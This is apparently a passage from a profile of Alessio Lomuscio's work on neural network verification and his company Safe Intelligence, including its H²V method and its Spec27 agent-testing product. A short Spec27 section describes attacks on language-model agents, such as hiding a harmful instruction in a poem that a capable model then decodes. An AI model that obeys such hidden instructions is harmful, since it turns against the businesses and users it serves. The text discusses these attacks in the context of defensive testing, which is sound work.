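| Secure AI Assistants | EPSRC | 2020–2024 |
| EVENFLOW, on forecasting complex events | European Union | 2022–2025 |

It is harder to judge whether the research has become a basis for government certification, as Jennings hoped. A verifier can supply evidence that a network has a given property, but a regulator still has to decide which properties to require.

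At some point the group changed its name from Verification of Autonomous Systems (VAS) to SAIL. SAIL's *Three new PhD students join the group!*, dated October 2019, already uses "SAIL (formerly VAS)", but other pages, including the group's own website, were still using VAS in 2022 and 2023. Most likely, the name changed later and somebody then edited the old post.

### Can exact verification keep up with larger networks?

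Complete verifiers always reach a definite answer given enough time, while incomplete ones may stop without one. Complete verifiers scale badly because, in the worst case, the number of combinations doubles with every unstable unit. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem".

Their competition, which Lomuscio's company helped to fund, shows how much the field has progressed. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. But researchers chose these problems as suitable tests, and a network's size is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of its tests change only one pixel. Two of the other networks are transformers, the type of network used in today's chatbots. The α,β-CROWN team made them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. Each has under 80,000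 parameters and classifies only about 60% of images correctly.

One way to cope is to train networks that are easier to verify. Lomuscio co-wrote a 2024 paper, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, on a training method that penalises a mixture of two things: the worst error that an attack can find, and the worst error that plain intervals allow. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used it to train six image classifiers for the 2026 competition, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results for two CIFAR-10 networks, where each brightness value could change by two steps:

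| Network | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

These results don't show which network is more robust. If each network were robust on every image for which verification timed out, the wider one would score 74.6% and the other 72.6%. The training method helps, but it doesn't solve the problem of scale. Kaulen concluded that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck, since better training is of limited use if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees.

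A better reply is that some safety-critical networks are small. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters. Checking one of their properties originally took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check. Exact verification is a realistic goal for networks of this size, but nothing in the competition suggests it is close for models with billions of parameters.

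### Is robustness enough?

Even with a fast verifier, a proof of local robustness covers only images close to one particular image. When 66% of test images come with a proof, that figure is an estimate of how the network will do on new images, much like ordinary accuracy, and not a guarantee about the next picture a car's camera takes.

The proof also covers only the changes that somebody thought to specify. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, point out that earlier methods check pixel noise and blur-like distortions separately, although real images can have both. In one of their tests, networks were robust on 56.3% of images under a restricted set of distortions, but on only 16.7% under distortion combined with noise. Some fall was inevitable because the combined test covers more images, but a fall this large means that passing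 the narrower test is weak evidence of robustness in real conditions. However, verification did expose the weakness once they used a broader specification, so the problem was in the choice of the narrower one.

An AI system needs some way to detect inputs unlike anything in its training data, because it may handle them badly. A 2026 paper by Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, listed in the *Publications* of the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence, is about detecting such inputs robustly.

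Lomuscio has also worked on specifications that go beyond robustness. In papers since 2018, he and his colleagues have treated a neural network as an agent acting in an environment and asked what can happen over several steps. These questions are like the ones he used MCMAS to answer, such as whether a vehicle can ever reach a dangerous state, and they don't depend on a set of correctly labelled images. But somebody has to supply a model of the environment. If the network works from camera images, the model must also cover what the camera would show in each situation, which is much harder to describe than the parts of a submarine.

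## What is Safe Intelligence, and what are his roles now?

Safe Intelligence sells software that checks AI models and makes them more robust. Lomuscio launched it as an Imperial spinout in 2021 and is its chief technology officer. Its chief executive, Steven Willmott, has a PhD in AI and led product and engineering at the company before taking his current role. Earlier, he founded 3scale, a software infrastructure company that Red Hat later bought.

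In *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, an Imperial news article, Silverman calls Lomuscio the founder and mentions no others. Parsers VC, an investor database, says "four world-leading researchers" founded the company in 2022 but doesn't name them. Companies House, the official register, lists a company's officers but not its founders. Its *Company Overview for SAFE INTELLIGENCE LIMITED (13521100)* lists Lomuscio as a director from 20 July 2021, with no other officers and no resignations.

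On 20 February 2025, the company announced £4.15 million of seed (early-stage) funding. Amadeus Capital Partners' *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to deliver advanced validation for reliable AI* (2025) lists Amadeus as the lead investor, OTB Ventures as a new investor and Vsquared Ventures as an existing investor.

### Checking a whole sunset at once

Silverman explains the product with the example of an AI autopilot landing an aircraft at sunset. An ordinary test shows how the autopilot copes with the light of one specific sunset, while the company's platform checks all the changes in lighting that a sunset could create. The platform applies the robustness verification from Lomuscio's research to changes that a customer cares about. An engineer can also widen the range of changes until the check fails, to find out how much fog or camera shake a runway detector can tolerate.

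The software also handles decision trees, which reach a result through a series of yes/no questions. Suppose a lender's tree approves anyone with an income of at least £30,000 and debts under £10,000, and an applicant reports an income of £31,000 and debts of £9,000. If each figure could be wrong by up to £500, the income is still at least £30,500 and the debts are at most £9,500, so the tree approves the loan in every case. If each could be wrong by up to £1,500, the income might be only £29,500, so the tree might decline the loan.

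One tree is easy to check, but models often add up the scores of many trees. If the inputs being checked can reach two endpoints in each of 100 trees, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. As with the on/off combinations in a neural network, many of these are impossible because no single input could produce them, and a verifier has to rule them out without listing them.

When a check fails, the platform can retrain the model, a step the company calls "robustification". *Go Beyond ML testing*, a copy of the company's product page, describes this as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) to remove the weaknesses. Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to any input, so proofs about the old version don't apply to the new one, and the engineer has to run the checks again.

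### Partners, but no named customers

When Safe Intelligence raised its money, its two best-known uses were still prospects. Silverman wrote that the company was working with partners on algorithms that lenders "could" use, and on systems for autonomous cargo aircraft that the aviation industry was still developing. Companies could join an early access programme, which gave them tools, model validation and hands-on support.

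By 2026 Willmott was talking about customers. He said the company had worked with quite a few people building product-support agents, but he didn't name any. There seems to be no public evidence that a lender or an aircraft in service relies on the company's checks, though some might, since banks and aircraft makers often keep their suppliers confidential.

The investors argue that fear is holding back demand. Manjari Chandran-Ramesh of Amadeus said that banks and insurers were keeping complex models away from customers and regulated work because they worried that the models weren't robust enough. This is plausible, but Amadeus had just invested in Safe Intelligence, which offers a remedy. Robustness also may not be the main obstacle, since a bank might hesitate just as much over privacy or over explaining its decisions.

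### H²V and the price of scale

The company's research includes H²V, a method for checking much larger image models than the group's earlier verifiers could handle. *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) describes the method, which is designed for geometric changes such as rotating, enlarging or shifting an image. A few numbers are enough to describe such a change.

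Suppose the input varies by two parameters, an angle and a zoom factor. The network is robust if its margin, the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class, stays positive for every permitted angle and zoom. The permitted pairs of values form a rectangle, and H²V runs a Hilbert curve through it. This curve is a line folded so densely that it fills the rectangle, so the method only has to search along a line for the lowest margin.

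It also needs a limit on how quickly the margin can change. With two numbers, the limit has this form, where H is called the Hölder constant:

difference in margin ≤ H × √(distance along the line)

Suppose H is 2, and the margin is 0.3 at two points that are 0.02 apart. Every point between them is within 0.01 of one or the other, so the margin there is at least 0.3 − 2 × √0.01 = 0.1. The whole stretch is safe, although the method ran the network at only two points.

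H is usually unknown, so H²V estimates it and refines the estimate during the search. If H were really 4, the margin between the same two points could fall to −0.1, and the method might declare a network robust when it wasn't.

Zhang and colleagues identify conditions under which H²V is provably sound, so that this can't happen. Outside those conditions, they use heuristics to reduce the risk. They found no incorrect results on a large set of problems from the neural network verification competition and from SoundnessBench, a collection designed to expose verifiers that give false assurances. This is good evidence that errors are rare, but a result outside the conditions is not a proof, so a customer who wants a guarantee would need to know whether their result meets them.

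The formula also suggests why the method suits geometric changes, which can be described with a few numbers. With six numbers instead of two, the square root becomes a sixth root, and for the same H the points in the example would have to be 10,000 times closer together. The method would be hopeless for thousands of independent pixel values. The size of the network matters less, because the search only runs the network and doesn't carry formulas through every layer.

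Zhang and colleagues tested H²V on vision transformers and on networks with up to 152 layers. They also report the first such checks of large networks that classify videos. According to a profile by AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, Safe Intelligence reported in 2025 that it had validated image classifiers with up to 300 million parameters. This is plausible, since one standard large vision transformer is about that size. A network that size is about 14 times as large as the largest one in the group's 2025 work on symbolic bounds, but those bounds don't depend on an estimated constant.

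### Spec27 tests agents without proving anything about them

In February 2025 Amadeus Capital Partners expected some of Safe Intelligence's techniques to apply to language models "at a later stage". Spec27, the product the company released for language models in 2026, works differently. Willmott wrote in his Product Hunt launch post, *Spec27*, that verification techniques developed for images and tables "don't translate well" to applications built on language models. The models and the range of possible inputs are huge, and people checking an application often have no access to the underlying model.

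Spec27 generates test cases from a specification and runs them on an agent through the same access users have, so its results cover only the cases it tries. It was free and in early access at launch.

*Spec-Driven Testing for Agents With A Brain the Size of A Planet* (Willmott, 2026), a conference talk given the day after the release, described what a specification for an agent should include. It starts with a set of good answers, but other requirements should be added. A shop's support agent might also have rules, such as never giving a discount of more than 10% or allowing a refund more than 30 days after a purchase. An airline's agent needs a list of the airline's destinations. The specification may also set out what users can do when logged in and how many typing errors the agent should tolerate.

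The software then varies the inputs to try to make the agent fail, and measures whether each variant still means roughly the same as the original. This measurement has to account for specialist vocabulary. A general language model might treat "gross profit" and "gross sales" as interchangeable, although they mean different things in business. Swapping them would change the question, so the test could mark a correct answer as a failure.

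Spec27 also uses the specification to look for security holes. Willmott argues that an agent is most vulnerable on the topics it is supposed to discuss, and can do the most damage through the tasks it is supposed to perform. He also argues that a more capable model isn't always safer. If an attacker hides a harmful instruction in a poem, a weak model may not understand it, while a stronger one may work it out and follow it.

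Willmott conceded that it is hard to be sure through testing that an agent never breaks a rule. If 10,000 randomly chosen conversations include no excessive discount, this shows only, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the agent gives such discounts in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 conversations. That could still be up to 300 in a million. Spec27 deliberately searches for faults instead of sampling at random, so it should find more of them, but its results don't support even this estimate.

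A method like H²V would work poorly here even with full access to the model, because it relies on a limit to how much the output can change between neighbouring inputs. With language, as Willmott pointed out, a tiny change to the input may produce a massive change in the output.

### His posts in late 2026

Lomuscio is chief technology officer of Safe Intelligence and is still Professor of Safe Artificial Intelligence at Imperial and head of SAIL. His Imperial College London website, *Towards Verifiable AI*, covers his research from 2025 onwards and still lists him as holding the Royal Academy of Engineering chair, so the Academy has very probably renewed it.

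Lomuscio was the founding Deputy Director, under Michael Luck, of the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, which King's College London and Imperial run together to train PhD students. UKRI (UK Research and Innovation) is the national public research funder. The centre's *People* page now lists him among its previous leaders. FMAI Lab's *Current members* page, which includes interns from autumn 2026, names Francesco Belardinelli, a senior lecturer in Lomuscio's department, as the centre's Deputy Director.

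Lomuscio's profile at King's College London still lists him as the centre's deputy director, but it is almost certainly out of date, since it also includes robot swarms among his current topics and his swarm research seems to have ended in about 2020. He keeps a link with the centre because SAIL recruits some of its PhD students through it.

### The lab's turn to agents and physical AI

Lomuscio gives "multimodal and agentic AI" as his research theme since 2025. Multimodal models handle more than one kind of data. His website lists vision-language models, which take in images and text, and vision-language-action models, which also produce commands for a robot. It also lists physical AI, meaning AI that controls machines in the real world. The Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab's applications now include conversational assistants and agents that run business workflows.

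In one respect this returns to his earlier subject. In the submarine study, he and his colleagues asked what a machine could do over a whole mission, and people will want to know the same about a robot that follows spoken instructions. But the submarine followed an engineering design with explicit rules, while vision-language-action models have no such rules and many have billions of parameters.

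The lab says it finds weaknesses in AI systems, establishes formal guarantees, trains systems to be robust and monitors them after deployment. For language-model agents, Spec27 already covers finding weaknesses and some of the monitoring. Guarantees are much harder, for the reasons Willmott gave. Unlike his customers, researchers can choose models whose parameters are public, but access to the parameters doesn't reduce the size of the models or the number of possible inputs. A more realistic first target may be a narrow property of a robot, such as never moving its arm into a certain area. Engineers can sometimes enforce that with a simple controller that overrides the model, and then verify the controller.

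### Public statements and commercial interests

Lomuscio's clearest public statement on AI safety since the start of 2025 is in the funding announcement of 20 February 2025. He said that hardware was already reliable and software "very dependable", and added, "We want to help society use robust AI as well." The announcement also contains stronger claims about the urgent need for validation, but doesn't attribute them to him.

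No statement has turned up from this period in which he discusses catastrophic risk from AI or how governments should regulate it. That absence is not evidence of what he thinks. The World Economic Forum's undated profile of him mentions an interest in how AI will affect society and labour but gives no position on either.

He has a commercial interest in the methods he recommends, because his company sells verification. Amadeus Capital Partners credits him with many patents on AI and its safety. The company and the lab also share people. *Making AI safe and secure*, a copy of the company's staff page, includes Panagiotis Kouvaros, Benedikt Brückner and Yanghao Zhang, all co-authors of his recent papers, and Zhang is also listed on Lomuscio's team at Imperial. The H²V paper's three authors therefore all have ties to a company that stands to gain from the method.

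Both of Lomuscio's roles are public. Silverman's article describes them, and the funding announcement gives his academic titles alongside his company post. SAIL's home page lists three partnerships, but the company isn't among them.

The interest matters more when a claim is harder for others to check. Other researchers can check a mathematical proof, and rival teams compete on shared problems in the verification competition. It is harder to check claims about how urgently businesses need verification, or about how reliable H²V is outside its soundness conditions, where the evidence comes from its developers' own experiments.
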